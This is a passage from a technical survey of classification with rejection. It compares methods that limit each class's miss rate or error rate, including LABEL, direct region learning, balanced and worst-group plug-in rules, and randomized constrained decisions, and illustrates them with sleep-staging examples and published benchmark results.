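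## Limiting how often each class is missed

SCRIB needs an elaborate search because class-specific risk counts only accepted cases, and every threshold affects which cases are accepted. The class miss rate counts all cases of a class, including rejected ones, so the miss rate for N1 depends only on the N1 threshold. This makes limits on miss rates much easier to meet.

### Two regions and their overlap

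Lei (2014), in *Classification with confidence*, set out the problem for two classes. The user chooses a limit $\alpha_k^*$ on each class's miss rate. The method then draws a region $C_k$ for each class that contains all but the permitted share of its cases. A case in only one region gets that region's label, and a case in the overlap is rejected. The aim is to make the overlap as small as possible:

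$$\min_{C_1, C_2} P(X \in C_1 \cap C_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(X \notin C_k \mid Y = k) \leq \alpha_k^*, \quad k = 1, 2,$$

with the further condition that the two regions together cover every possible case.

Wang and Qiao (2018) explain in *Learning Confidence Sets using Support Vector Machines* that the best regions come from two cutoffs on the probability of class 2. If each class may be missed at most 10% of the time, $C_2$ starts at the probability that 90% of true class 2 cases reach, and $C_1$ ends at the probability that 90% of true class 1 cases do not exceed. Lei's method estimates the probabilities, then finds the cutoffs.

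In the earlier example of two equally common bell curves with centres two units apart, limits of 10% produce regions that each extend 0.28 units past the midpoint. Their overlap contains 14% of each class. The last column below repeats the earlier rejection rates for the same limits on class-specific risk.

| Limit for each class | Rejected, limiting miss rate | Resulting class-specific risk | Rejected, limiting class-specific risk |
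|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 12% | 19% |
| 5% | 31% | 7% | 43% |
| 1% | 62% | 3% | 81% |

A limit on the miss rate is easier to meet, but it leaves a higher error rate among the accepted cases.

### One quantile per class

Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, extended this approach to any number of classes. Their method is LABEL, which served as a baseline in the tests of SCRIB. Like SCRIB, it is a set classifier with one threshold per class, but it chooses the thresholds to solve

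$$\min_H E\,|H(X)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(k \notin H(X) \mid Y = k) \leq \alpha_k^* \ \text{ for every } k,$$

where $|H(X)|$ is the number of labels in the set.

To find the threshold for N1, the user takes the true N1 epochs in the validation set and sorts their N1 scores. Suppose there are 20:

0.04, 0.09, 0.13, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.34, 0.38, 0.41, 0.45, 0.48, 0.52, 0.55, 0.59, 0.63, 0.68, 0.74, 0.81, 0.88.

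A 10% limit allows two misses in 20, so the threshold is the third-lowest score, 0.13. The 18 epochs that score at least 0.13 keep N1 in their sets. Any higher threshold would miss a third epoch and raise the miss rate to 15%. (Sadinle and colleagues also give a correction for small samples, which would lower the threshold to 0.09.)

This calculation doesn't use the other classes' scores. With five stages, the user sorts five lists and needs no random starts or penalty weights. The user can also change the limit for N1 later without recomputing the other thresholds.

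Suppose the same procedure gives thresholds of 0.55 for wake and 0.40 for N2. Four new epochs then get these sets:

| Wake score | N2 score | N1 score | LABEL's set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | {wake} | label wake |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | {wake, N1} | reject |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | {N1} | label N1 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | empty | reject |

The second epoch is probably wake, but it goes to the technician because the N1 threshold is low. When the network is poor at recognizing N1, many of the epochs rejected to meet a strict N1 limit are therefore wake or N2.

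The third epoch gets the label with the lowest of its three scores. If the scores are accurate, that label is wrong 80% of the time. LABEL still meets its limits, because up to 10% of wake cases and 10% of N2 cases can be missed, and this epoch adds only a little to each miss rate.

### Why these sets are the smallest

Sadinle and colleagues proved that no other rule with the same miss rates has a smaller average set, provided that the scores are the true probabilities. Let $C_k$ be the region of cases whose set includes class $k$. The average set size is the sum of the sizes of these regions:

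$$E\,|H(X)| = \sum_k P(X \in C_k).$$

The miss rate of class $k$ depends only on $C_k$, so each region can be chosen separately. We want the $C_k$ that contains the smallest share of all cases while still containing a share $1-\alpha_k^*$ of class $k$. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, gives this region.

1. Let $C$ contain every case whose probability of class $k$ is at least $t$, with $t$ chosen so that $C$ contains exactly the required share of class $k$. Let $D$ be any other region that contains at least as much of class $k$.
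2. Set aside the cases that are in both regions. Let $a$ be the share of all cases that are only in $C$, and $b$ the share that are only in $D$.
3. Every case that is only in $C$ has a probability of at least $t$, so these cases include a share of at least $ta$ from class $k$. Every case that is only in $D$ has a probability below $t$, so these include at most $tb$.
4. Since $D$ contains at least as much of class $k$ as $C$, $tb$ must be at least $ta$. So $b \geq a$, and $D$ is at least as large as $C$.

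With a threshold of 0.13 for N1, removing 100 epochs from the region loses at least 13 true N1 epochs on average. Any 100 epochs from outside the region contain fewer than 13 on average, so replacing the lost ones takes more than 100 outside epochs.

For each class $k$, LABEL uses the smallest region that includes a fixed share of the class's true members, so it adds the label to as few cases from other classes as possible.

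The proof assumes that the probabilities are the true ones and that no group of cases is tied exactly at the threshold. The limits can be met without true probabilities. If the network's scores are poor, the quantile for N1 falls until enough N1 epochs pass it, so the sets grow while the miss rate stays near its limit.

### Small sets can mean more rejections

With two classes and no empty sets, every set has one or two labels, so the average set size is 1 plus the rejection rate, and minimizing one also minimizes the other. This is no longer true with three or more classes.

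Suppose one group of epochs has the set {wake, N2} and a 0.12 probability of N1, while another has the set {wake} and a 0.14 probability of N1. Adding N1 to six epochs in the second group covers an expected $6 \times 0.14 = 0.84$ true N1 epochs and causes six new rejections. Adding it to seven epochs in the first group also covers $7 \times 0.12 = 0.84$, but causes no new rejections because the technician already has to look at those epochs. LABEL adds N1 to the second group because that takes six added labels instead of seven.

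The effect can be large. Sadinle and colleagues compared LABEL with Chow's rule on measurements of abalone in three age groups and on images of handwritten digits. The two methods had about the same overall miss rate, with each rejection by Chow's rule counted as a set of all labels. The rejection rates below follow from the average set sizes they report.

| Data | LABEL, average set | LABEL, rejected | Chow's rule, average set | Chow's rule, rejected |
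|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 3 classes | 1.77 | 77% | 2.02 | 51% |
| Digits, 10 classes | 1.27 | 19% to 25% | 2.09 | 12% |

(For abalone, the calculation uses the finding that LABEL never put young and old in the same set. For digits, the range comes from the published counts of how often each pair of digits shared a set.)

LABEL produced smaller sets on average than Chow's rule on both datasets, but it rejected more cases. The extra rejections had some benefit for the abalone, because Chow's rule missed 22% of the middle age group, whereas LABEL aimed for at most 10% in every group. The smaller sets are also more useful to a reviewer, who learns that a digit is a 3 or a 5 instead of only that it is doubtful. But average set size is the wrong measure for a hospital that wants to reduce its technicians' workload.

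*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (Wang, Sun and Dobriban, 2025) addresses this by combining a fixed penalty for any set with more than one label and a smaller penalty for each label. Take the earlier epoch, with scores of 0.48 for N1, 0.40 for N2, 0.05 each for wake and REM, and 0.02 for N3. Let the fixed penalty be 1 and the penalty per label 0.1. Going from {N1} to {N1, N2} adds 1.1 to the penalty and 0.40 to the probability covered, a ratio of 2.75. Going straight from {N1} to the four most likely labels adds 1.3 and 0.50, a ratio of 2.6. The second ratio is lower because extra labels add little penalty once the epoch is rejected anyway, so the method moves from one label to four. The disadvantage is that the technician no longer learns that N1 and N2 are the main candidates.

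In tests on image classification and multiple-choice questions, this method increased the share of single-label sets, sometimes by over 20%, with little effect on average set size. Its guarantee covers the miss rate for all classes together, but Wang and colleagues note that users can apply their scoring method class by class.

### Empty sets

As with SCRIB, a set can be empty only if the thresholds add up to more than 1, as they do in the example above (1.08). This happens when the limits are loose or the classes are easy to separate. In the bell-curve example, one cutoff at the midpoint misses 15.9% of each class, so with limits of 20% there is a gap between the regions, and 8% of each class falls in it. Unusual cases that resemble none of the classes can also get empty sets.

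An empty set counts as a miss for the true class, even though the technician will see the case. Sadinle and colleagues offer two ways to fill empty sets, and both can only lower the miss rates.

The quick way to fill empty sets is to give those cases the label that an ordinary classifier would choose. The average set size then exceeds the minimum by at most the share of cases that had empty sets, and with two classes it equals the minimum. But this method accepts doubtful cases. In the bell-curve example, the gap lies around the midpoint, where the two classes are hardest to tell apart. Lei's condition that the regions cover every case has a similar weakness, because labelling the whole gap as either class satisfies it.

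The other way, called accretive completion, lowers the thresholds until they add up to no more than 1:

1. For each class, compute how much the average set size would grow if its threshold fell by a small step.
2. Lower only the threshold that adds the least.
3. Repeat until the sum of the thresholds is at most 1.

Sadinle and colleagues applied this method to measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species, limiting the miss rate to 2% for each species. The thresholds began at 0.999, 0.585 and 0.660, and ended at 0.376, 0.203 and 0.411. All but one flower then had a single label, and that flower was on the border between two species.

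With limits of 5%, some images of handwritten digits had empty sets. Accretive completion gave several labels to some of these images, many of which looked ambiguous even to people. Filling each empty set with only the most likely digit would have hidden that ambiguity. Accretive completion also reduced the overall miss rate to 2%, well below the 5% the user had asked for, but it assigned more labels per image.

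### Learning the regions directly

Lei's method and LABEL both depend on good probability estimates. Wang and Qiao point out that estimating probabilities can be harder than classifying, especially when each case has many measurements. For two classes, they trained a support vector machine to find both edges of the rejected region. A support vector machine learns a boundary between classes without estimating probabilities.

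*Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (September 2026) develops this approach by training two functions, $f_0$ and $f_1$, together. A case $x$ belongs to the region for class $j$ if $f_j(x) \geq 0$, and the system abstains if the case is in both regions. Training minimizes the overlap between the regions subject to a miss-rate limit for each class. A case outside both regions is labeled class 0, so no prediction set is empty.

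The paper gives upper and lower bounds on how much data this takes. Let $n$ be the number of training cases, and let $d$ measure the flexibility of the family of rules that the method can choose from. (Formally, $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the family can divide into included and excluded in every possible way.) With high probability, the learned rule's rejection rate exceeds the lowest possible rate for that family by at most about

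$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. No method can improve on this order in the worst case, so halving the excess takes roughly four times as much data. The constants are unspecified, so the result cannot tell a hospital how many recordings it needs.

The proof of the lower bound uses pairs of points in which one point suits class 0 slightly better and the other suits class 1 slightly better. The difference is so small that it is impossible to tell reliably from $n$ cases which is which, and wrong guesses force the two regions to overlap.

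The upper bound also lets each miss rate exceed its limit by a small amount, called slack, of order $\sqrt{d/n_j}$, where $n_j$ is the number of training cases in class $j$. The protection is weakest for rare classes because a class with a hundredth as many cases as the other has about ten times as much slack.

Some slack is unavoidable. Suppose the only possible cases are $a$ and $b$. Class 0 is 5% $a$ and 95% $b$, and class 1 is 95% $a$ and 5% $b$. Labelling $b$ as class 0 and $a$ as class 1 misses exactly 5% of each class and rejects nothing. If the user requires miss rates strictly below 5%, each class's region must contain both cases, so the system rejects everything. Real scores are seldom this coarse, but a method that aims slightly below the limit for safety can cause a similar jump in rejections when many cases share nearly the same score.

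The paper's remedy is to randomize. If the limit is $\alpha_j^*$ and the slack is $\epsilon_j$, the method uses the learned region with probability

$$q_j = \frac{\alpha_j^*}{\alpha_j^* + \epsilon_j},$$

and otherwise uses a region that contains every case. The average miss rate is then at most $q_j(\alpha_j^* + \epsilon_j) = \alpha_j^*$. With a 5% limit and one point of slack, $q_j$ is $5/6$. If both classes have this slack, randomizing can add up to 33 percentage points to the rejection rate. With a tenth of a point of slack, it adds at most about 4.

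The guarantee holds on average over the random draws. A user who draws only once may get the learned region, whose miss rate can be 6%. Drawing again for each case avoids this, but then two identical epochs may be treated differently.

### Two losses for the overlap

Counts of misses and rejections jump as the functions change, which makes them hard to minimize. The paper replaces them with smoother losses, such as the hinge loss $h(u) = \max(0,\, 1+u)$. It offers two ways to measure the overlap:

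$$\text{additive: } \max\{0,\ h(f_0) + h(f_1) - 1\}, \qquad \text{product: } h(f_0)\, h(f_1).$$

The product and additive losses are both at least 1 for every rejected case, but they differ on accepted cases. If $f_0 = 3$ and $f_1 = -2$, the case is clearly in class 0's region only, so its loss should be 0. The product loss is $4 \times 0 = 0$, but the additive loss is $4 + 0 - 1 = 3$, which penalizes the system for being confident. The advantage of the additive loss is that training is guaranteed to approach the best solution for simple models, such as linear ones. There is no such guarantee for the product loss, or for neural networks with either loss.

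The paper compares neural networks trained with these losses against Lei's method, with each class's miss rate limited to 5%. The table shows the average rejection rate over ten runs and its standard deviation. For the product loss, it also shows the higher of the two classes' average miss rates.

| Data | Lei's method, rejected | Additive loss, rejected | Product loss, rejected | Product loss, higher miss rate |
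|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebral Column (spine disorders) | 35% ± 12 | 31% ± 12 | 26% ± 10 | 5.4% |
| MAGIC (telescope events) | 60% ± 2 | 51% ± 9 | 43% ± 3 | 4.9% |
| Phoneme (vowel sounds) | 56% ± 3 | 53% ± 6 | 45% ± 3 | 5.5% |
| Sensorless Drive (motor currents) | 28% ± 15 | 6% ± 5 | 2% ± 1 | 5.4% |
| Brain signals, one person | 23% ± 41 | 0.5% ± 1 | 0.7% ± 1 | 6.6% |
| Simulated bell curves | 60% ± 2 | 51% ± 9 | 41% ± 4 | 6.1% |

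The result for MAGIC is convincing because the dataset has 19,020 cases, the 16-point difference is far larger than the spread, and both miss rates are within the limit. Vertebral Column has only 310 patients, and its nine-point difference is smaller than either method's standard deviation. Each test set contains about 30 healthy patients, so two errors among them exceed the 5% limit.

On the brain signals, Lei's method rejected an average of 23% of inputs over ten runs, with a spread close to the largest possible for that average. It must therefore have rejected nearly everything in about two runs and little in the others.

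Lei's method thresholds fairly simple probability estimates, while the new method uses neural networks in most of the tests, so some of the improvement may come from the stronger model rather than from direct learning. A better test would compare direct learning with LABEL's quantiles applied to the scores of a similar network.

### Learning regions for many classes

With more than two classes, direct learning is straightforward if the aim is to keep the sets small on average. *Learning Acceptance Regions for Many Classes with Anomaly Detection* (Wang and Qiao, 2022) learns one region per class, as LABEL does, and trains each region separately, so a computer can train them all at the same time. For each class $k$, the method uses labelled cases of that class to enforce the miss-rate limit and unlabelled cases from the place of use to estimate the region's size. It can therefore adapt to a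 clinic with a different mix of stages, as long as each stage looks the same there.

This method does not fill empty sets, because an empty set can be a sign that a case may belong to a class absent from training. In sleep staging, an empty set might indicate a loose electrode, and filling it with the most likely stage would remove that warning.

Minimizing rejections does not divide up this way, because whether adding N1 to a set causes a rejection depends on which labels the set already contains. The method therefore has to consider the regions together. A practical option is to keep SCRIB's search and replace class-specific risk with the miss rate in its penalties. The user would lose LABEL's simplicity but would minimize rejections directly.

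### When most accepted labels are wrong

As the invented sleep data showed earlier, a class can meet its miss-rate limit while most of its accepted cases get a wrong label. If the system rejects a share $\rho_k$ of class $k$, a miss-rate limit of $\alpha_k^*$ guarantees only that

$$r_k \leq \frac{\alpha_k^*}{1-\rho_k}.$$

With a 10% limit for N1, the error rate among accepted N1 epochs can reach 20% if the system rejects half of N1 epochs and 50% if it rejects four fifths. If it rejects 90%, every N1 epoch it accepts could be misclassified. The limit is therefore least informative for the hard classes, which the system rejects most often.

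On the telescope data, Lei's method and the product loss both had miss rates close to 5%, but about 12% of the labels from Lei's method were wrong, compared with about 8% for the product loss. Lei's method had the higher error rate because it accepted fewer cases but made a similar number of errors.

A user can try to reach a target for class-specific risk by tightening the miss-rate limit. In the bell-curve example, a limit of 10% gives a risk of 12%, and lowering the limit to 8.1% reduces the risk to 10%, with 19% of cases rejected. This may fail for a class like N1. Each stricter limit causes more rejections, and if these remove correct labels as fast as wrong ones, the risk stays the same.

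## Weighting classes instead of fixing a target for each

Limiting class-specific risk or miss rates requires the user to choose a limit for every class. This is feasible for the five classes in sleep staging, but hardly for the 8,143 species in iNaturalist, a collection of photographs. The iNaturalist test set also has only three images of each species, too few to check whether a classifier meets such limits.

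With so many classes, the user can aim for a low average of the error rates, or for the lowest possible error where the system does worst. Single classes are often too small to measure, so these aims usually apply to groups of classes. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, work with long-tailed data, in which some classes are common and many are rare. They put the common classes in a "head" group and the rare ones in a "tail" group, and minimize the balanced risk:

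$$R_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g} r_g + c\,P(\text{not } A), \qquad r_g = P(\hat{y}(X) \neq Y \mid Y \in g,\ A).$$

Here $G$ is the number of groups, $r_g$ is the error rate among accepted cases of group $g$, and $c$ is the cost of a rejection. A wrong label counts as an error even if it belongs to the right group.

In the invented sleep data, we can treat wake and N2 as the common group and N1 as the rare one. Without rejection, the two groups' error rates are 5.2% and 54%, which average 29.6%. At a threshold of 0.7, they are 3.3% and 63.3%, which average 33.3%. The threshold nearly halves the overall risk but raises the balanced risk, even before adding any penalty for rejections.

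### Why fixed weights fail

A standard way to balance the errors of a classifier that has to answer every case is to weight each class by the inverse of its share of the data. The common sleep stages have nine times as many epochs as N1, so an error on N1 counts nine times as much as an error on a common stage.

When the classifier can abstain, error rates are calculated over accepted cases only. At a threshold of 0.7, the system accepts 845 common epochs and 30 N1 epochs. One more error adds 1/30 to N1's error rate and 1/845 to the common group's, so an N1 error counts 28 times as much. At 0.9, the system accepts 720 common epochs and 5 N1 epochs, so an N1 error counts 144 times as much.

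Write $a_g = P(Y \in g,\ A)$ for the share of all cases that belong to group $g$ and are accepted. The balanced risk is then

$$R_{\text{bal}} = \sum_g w_g\, P(\hat{y}(X) \neq Y,\ Y \in g,\ A) + c\,P(\text{not } A), \qquad w_g = \frac{1}{G\,a_g}.$$

The user needs the weights $w_g$ to decide which cases to reject, but the weights depend on which cases the system rejects, so the user can't set them correctly in advance.

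### The best rule

Narasimhan and colleagues derived the form of the best rule. If the scores are the true probabilities, and the best solution accepts at least some cases from every group, the rule outputs the class with the highest weighted score, $w_{g(k)}\,m_k(x)$, where $g(k)$ is the group of class $k$. It rejects the case if

$$\max_k\, w_{g(k)}\, m_k(x) < \sum_j \left(w_{g(j)} - \mu_{g(j)}\right) m_j(x) - c.$$

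The condition is easier to read with the terms rearranged. The rule rejects if

$$\sum_{j \neq \hat{y}} w_{g(j)}\, m_j(x) > c + \sum_j \mu_{g(j)}\, m_j(x).$$

The left side is the expected loss from giving the label, which is the sum, over the other classes, of each class's probability times the weight of an error on it. The right side is the largest expected loss at which the rule still labels the case. It starts at $c$, the loss assigned to a rejection, and changes by $\mu_g$ in proportion to the probability that the case belongs to group $g$. A higher $\mu_g$ makes the rule label more cases from that group.

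Differentiating the balanced risk shows that $\mu_g = w_g r_g$ at the optimum. This term appears because accepting a case also enlarges the group over which the error rate is computed. If 40% of the accepted N1 epochs have a wrong label, accepting another with a 30% chance of error lowers N1's error rate. The rule therefore accepts cases more readily from groups with high error rates.

The threshold depends on all the scores, so it varies from case to case, unlike in Chow's rule. With two classes, each in its own group, the rule simplifies to a fixed cutoff for each predicted label, as in the method of Fumera and colleagues.

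### Fitting the rule to data

The plug-in algorithm of Narasimhan and colleagues puts an ordinary network's scores into this formula in place of the true probabilities. It then searches for the other quantities on the validation set. With two groups, the right side of the rearranged condition becomes $\tau + d\,m_{\text{tail}}(x)$, where $m_{\text{tail}}(x)$ is the total score of the tail classes, $d$ is the difference between the two values of $\mu$, and $\tau$ is a constant. The search runs as follows:

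1. Pick a trial value of $d$ and starting values for the accepted shares $a_g$.
2. Compute the weights from the accepted shares and apply the rule to the validation set, with $\tau$ set to reject the desired share of cases.
3. Count the accepted cases in each group and use these counts as the new accepted shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, ten times in the published experiments.
5. Do the same for other values of $d$ and keep the rule with the lowest average group error.

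The table follows one epoch through an update, with scores of 0.90 for wake and 0.05 each for N2 and N1. Here $d$ is 1 and $\tau$ stays at 0.45, so the largest acceptable loss is $0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50$. The starting shares come from the threshold of 0.7. Applying the rule to all 1,000 epochs then happens to accept 800 common epochs and 60 N1 epochs.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
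| Accepted shares (common, N1) | 0.845, 0.030 | 0.800, 0.060 |
| Weights (common, N1) | 0.59, 16.7 | 0.63, 8.3 |
| Weighted scores (wake, N2, N1) | 0.53, 0.03, 0.83 | 0.56, 0.03, 0.42 |
| Best label | N1 | wake |
| Expected loss from that label | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Decision | reject | label wake |

Before the update, the N1 weight is so large that N1 is the best label for an epoch that is almost certainly wake. Accepting more N1 epochs halves the weight, so the epoch gets the label wake. The weights can also change labels for the worse. An epoch with scores of 0.55 for wake, 0.05 for N2 and 0.40 for N1 gets the label N1 both before and after the update, although that label has a 60% chance of being wrong.

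Narasimhan and colleagues tried only the values 1, 6 and 11 for $d$. On one dataset they also tried a finer grid, together with an exhaustive search over the accepted shares. Their summary measure of error (lower is better) fell from 0.282 to 0.264 on the validation data, but only from 0.291 to 0.284 on the test data, a difference within the margin of error. More than half of the validation gain therefore came from overfitting the validation set. With more groups, a grid would need too many combinations, so they suggest adjusting the values of $\mu_g$ step by step.

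### Raising the weight of the worst group

A low average can still hide a bad group. Error rates of 5% and 35% have the same average as 20% and 20%. To reduce the highest error rate, Narasimhan and colleagues give each group an importance $b_g$, so that its weight becomes $w_g = b_g/a_g$. The importances start equal and always sum to one. After each run of the plug-in algorithm, they change in proportion to

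$$b_g \leftarrow b_g\, e^{\xi r_g},$$

where $\xi$ sets the size of the step. The algorithm fits the rule on one part of the validation set and measures the error rates on the other.

If $\xi$ is 1 and the error rates are 5% for the common stages and 40% for N1, the importances change from 0.50 each to 0.41 for the common stages and 0.59 for N1. The algorithm then fits a new rule with these values. N1's importance keeps growing as long as its error rate is higher, and it falls if the common stages' error rate becomes higher.

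The theory behind this procedure covers a system that picks at random among the rules from all the rounds, because the lowest worst-group error can require mixing several rules. Narasimhan and colleagues bound how far this system can be from the optimum, but for two groups and the 25 rounds they used, one term of the bound alone is 33 percentage points. Their experiments used only the last rule, which the bound does not cover, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from its test results.

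### Results on long-tailed images

Narasimhan and colleagues tested the rules on long-tailed versions of three image collections: CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ImageNet (1,000) and iNaturalist (8,143). Tail classes, defined as those with at most 20 training images, made up 3% of cases in CIFAR-100, 2% in ImageNet and 12% in iNaturalist.

For each method, the researchers plotted the error against the share of rejected cases and computed the area under this risk-coverage curve. The area is roughly the average error over all rejection rates, so lower is better. Each cell gives two areas, both averaged over five trials. The first is for the mean of the two groups' error rates, and the second is for the worse of the two rates.

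| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | 0.509 / 0.883 | 0.409 / 0.685 | 0.131 / 0.162 |
| Chow's rule, balanced training | 0.359 / 0.570 | 0.213 / 0.274 | 0.111 / 0.114 |
| Chow's rule, worst-group training | 0.325 / 0.333 | 0.197 / 0.211 | 0.110 / 0.117 |
| Plug-in, balanced | 0.292 / 0.416 | 0.205 / 0.248 | 0.108 / 0.118 |
| Plug-in, worst-group | 0.287 / 0.321 | 0.198 / 0.213 | 0.108 / 0.113 |

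With Chow's rule on CIFAR-100, the worse group's labels were wrong about 88% of the time on average. The worst-group plug-in reduced this to 32% by changing only the decision rule. Chow's rule still had the lowest overall error, as expected, because the other methods give up accuracy on common classes.

The table also shows how much accuracy they give up. The balanced figure is the average of the two groups' areas, so the better group's area is twice that figure minus the worse group's area. On CIFAR-100 this is 0.135 for Chow's rule, 0.253 for the worst-group plug-in and 0.317 for Chow's rule with worst-group training. The plug-in and the retrained network protect the worse group about equally well there, but the plug-in does less harm to the better group. On ImageNet, both give the better group an area of about 0.183.

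These 2024 results come from ResNets, a network design from the mid-2010s. Stronger networks would make fewer errors, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the error levels.

The tests were also more favorable to tail classes than most real data would be. The original test sets contain the same number of images for each class, and the researchers imitated a long tail by weighting the images. They set aside a fifth of the images for validation, so on CIFAR-100 every class, including those in the tail, had about 20 validation images. A hospital's validation set would have far fewer cases of a rare disease than of a common one.

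### Retraining the network or changing the rule

Balanced training multiplies each training case's loss by the inverse of its group's share of the data. A network that minimizes this loss perfectly outputs scores proportional to $m_k(x)/\pi_{g(k)}$, where $\pi_g$ is the share of group $g$. Applying Chow's rule to these scores means rejecting a case if

$$\sum_{j \neq \hat{y}} \frac{m_j(x)}{\pi_{g(j)}} > c \sum_j \frac{m_j(x)}{\pi_{g(j)}}.$$

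Like the best rule, this one compares an expected weighted loss with a largest acceptable loss, but its weights are based on each group's share of all cases instead of accepted cases. An N1 error would therefore count nine times as much as an error on a common case, regardless of which cases the system rejects. The largest acceptable loss for each group also has to be proportional to that group's weight, whereas in the best rule the two can vary separately. Narasimhan and colleagues proved that no fixed reweighting of the training loss produces the best rule.

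Worst-group training minimizes the highest average loss of any group:

$$\min_\theta\, \max_g\, E\left[\text{loss}_\theta(X, Y) \mid Y \in g\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. This is how Jones and colleagues reduced the disparities between groups. It worked because the training also made the worst group's confidence scores more similar to those of the other cases, although small gaps remained on the bird photographs and chest X-rays.

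Changing only the rule takes less work than changing the training. The user needs only the network's scores and a labelled validation set, and can choose a different aim later without retraining. This suits a hospital that buys a finished classifier and cannot retrain it. The worst-group training in these experiments also needed two extra settings, which Narasimhan and colleagues had to tune on validation data.

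A decision rule can only use the information in the scores. If a network gives N1 and N2 epochs identical scores, no weights will separate them, though retraining might. It is reasonable to try the plug-in first and retrain if the hard group's error stays too high at every workable rejection rate.

### What the weights do not guarantee

Weighting does not guarantee any class or group an error rate below a given number. The worst-group plug-in reduces the error as far as it can, which may be to 5% or only to 50%. On CIFAR-100, the worse group still had an average error of about 32%. A user who needs a 10% limit has to measure the error afterwards and may find it is too high.

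Weighting also does not limit how much of a group the system rejects. Like SCRIB's loss, the balanced risk can favour rejecting most of a small group. Suppose the rejection cost is 0.2, and the system accepts every case in a tail group that makes up 3% of all cases but gets half of them wrong. If it could instead reject 90% of the tail and get only 10% of the remaining tail cases wrong, the error part of the balanced risk would fall by 0.2, while the cost of rejections would rise by about 0.005. Narasimhan and colleagues do not report rejection rates by group, so their results do not show how often this happens.

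Penalizing each group's rejections separately would help, as with SCRIB, but Schreuder and Chzhen point out that nobody can tell in advance which penalties will give a usable rejection rate.

Group averages can also hide failures on individual classes. A tail group with an error rate of 20% may contain classes that the system always gets wrong. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026), which studies training on long-tailed data, notes that a network can misclassify every training example of a class even when the average for its group looks acceptable. The paper still measures performance by group because figures for single classes are too unstable.

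*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) similarly criticizes abstention methods that check fairness only for broad groups of people. It also finds that abstaining on low confidence affects small subgroups most. Its method uses data from the broader groups that contain a small subgroup, and abstains only when the evidence rules out every fair prediction.

The balanced risk counts every error on a tail case the same, whichever wrong label the case receives. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification*, extend the idea of weighting by treating some confusions as worse than others. If healthy people are the head class and patients the tail class, calling a patient healthy is more serious than the reverse. Their decision rule accounts for this difference, and they introduce the False Head Rate to measure errors that label tail cases as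 head.

*Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applies weighting to systems that send each case to one of several experts, which can be people or models. If one expert is best for most cases, an ordinary system tends to send it nearly everything and underuse the specialists. The method corrects this by adjusting the margin required to choose each expert during training. Balancing the classes would not solve the problem, because the best expert for a case may not depend on its class. The method could help a clinic divide rejected cases among reviewers, but it does not control the error rate of any class.

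### Setting limits with randomized decisions

Users who do need numerical limits can set them without retraining by using a more general method. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, let the system choose its output at random, with probabilities that depend on the case. The possible outputs $a$ are the classes and "reject". Each output has a loss $\ell(x,a)$, and an amount $s_j(x,a)$ that it adds to limit $j$. The method minimizes the average loss while keeping the average of every $s_j$ at or below zero. Its solution has the form

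$$P(\text{output } a \mid x) \propto \exp\left(-\beta\left[\ell(x,a) + \sum_j \lambda_j\, s_j(x,a)\right]\right).$$

The penalties $\lambda_j$ enforce the limits, and $\beta$ controls the randomness. With a large $\beta$, the system almost always picks the output with the lowest total in the square brackets.

The method can handle any limit on an average over cases and outputs. Chzhen and colleagues give examples for the overall rejection rate, the share of all cases that the system accepts and mislabels, several definitions of fairness, and the share of decisions that differ from an older classifier's.

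Class-specific risk does not seem to fit, because its denominator changes with the rule. But for a fixed target $r_k^*$, multiplying both sides by the share of class $k$ that the system accepts gives

$$P(\hat{Y} \neq k,\ A \mid Y = k) - r_k^*\, P(A \mid Y = k) \leq 0,$$

which is an average of the right kind. The amount is $m_k(x)(1 - r_k^*)$ for a label other than $k$, $-m_k(x)\,r_k^*$ for the label $k$, and zero for a rejection. Caps on a class's rejection rate, miss rate or predicted-class error fit in the same way, so the user can combine an error limit and a rejection cap for N1.

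The balanced risk does not fit because it adds several ratios whose denominators all change. A user can still reduce the highest class error by setting the same target for every class and lowering it until no rule meets all the limits.

This example uses the two epochs with a wake score of 0.72 from the explanation of SCRIB. The loss is 1 for a rejection and 0 for a label, every stage has a risk target of 10%, and the penalties are 8 for N1 and 4 for the other stages.

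| Wake score | N2 score | N1 score | Total for "wake" | Total for "reject" | Likely output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 1.66 | 1 | reject |
| 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 1 | wake |

The higher penalty for N1 makes the system reject the epoch that might be N1 and accept the one that might be N2. With $\beta = 10$, the second epoch is labeled wake 89% of the time and goes to a technician otherwise. With $\beta = 50$, it is labeled wake more than 99.99% of the time, so two identical epochs would almost always be treated the same way.

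The method finds the penalties from cases without labels, which are often easy to collect. With $T$ such cases, the average amount by which the system exceeds its limits has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the other comes from errors in the estimated amounts $s_j$. For a cap on the overall rejection rate, these amounts are known exactly, so the second part disappears. The guarantee also assumes that some rule can meet all the limits by some margin.

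In a small test on data about crime and income, Chzhen and colleagues capped the overall rejection rate at values from 20% down to 1.25%. Their method performed much like one designed only to cap that rate, and using 800 unlabelled cases instead of 100 made little difference. They did not include limits for individual classes in the rejection tests.

Such limits are harder to guarantee because they depend on the scores $m_k(x)$. If a network gives true N1 epochs an N1 score of 0.05 when the correct probability is 0.30, the method underestimates how many N1 epochs it mislabels. More unlabelled recordings would not correct this, since they do not show which epochs are really N1. The user needs labelled N1 epochs to check whether the system meets its limit.

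## Checking the limits on limited data, especially for rare classes

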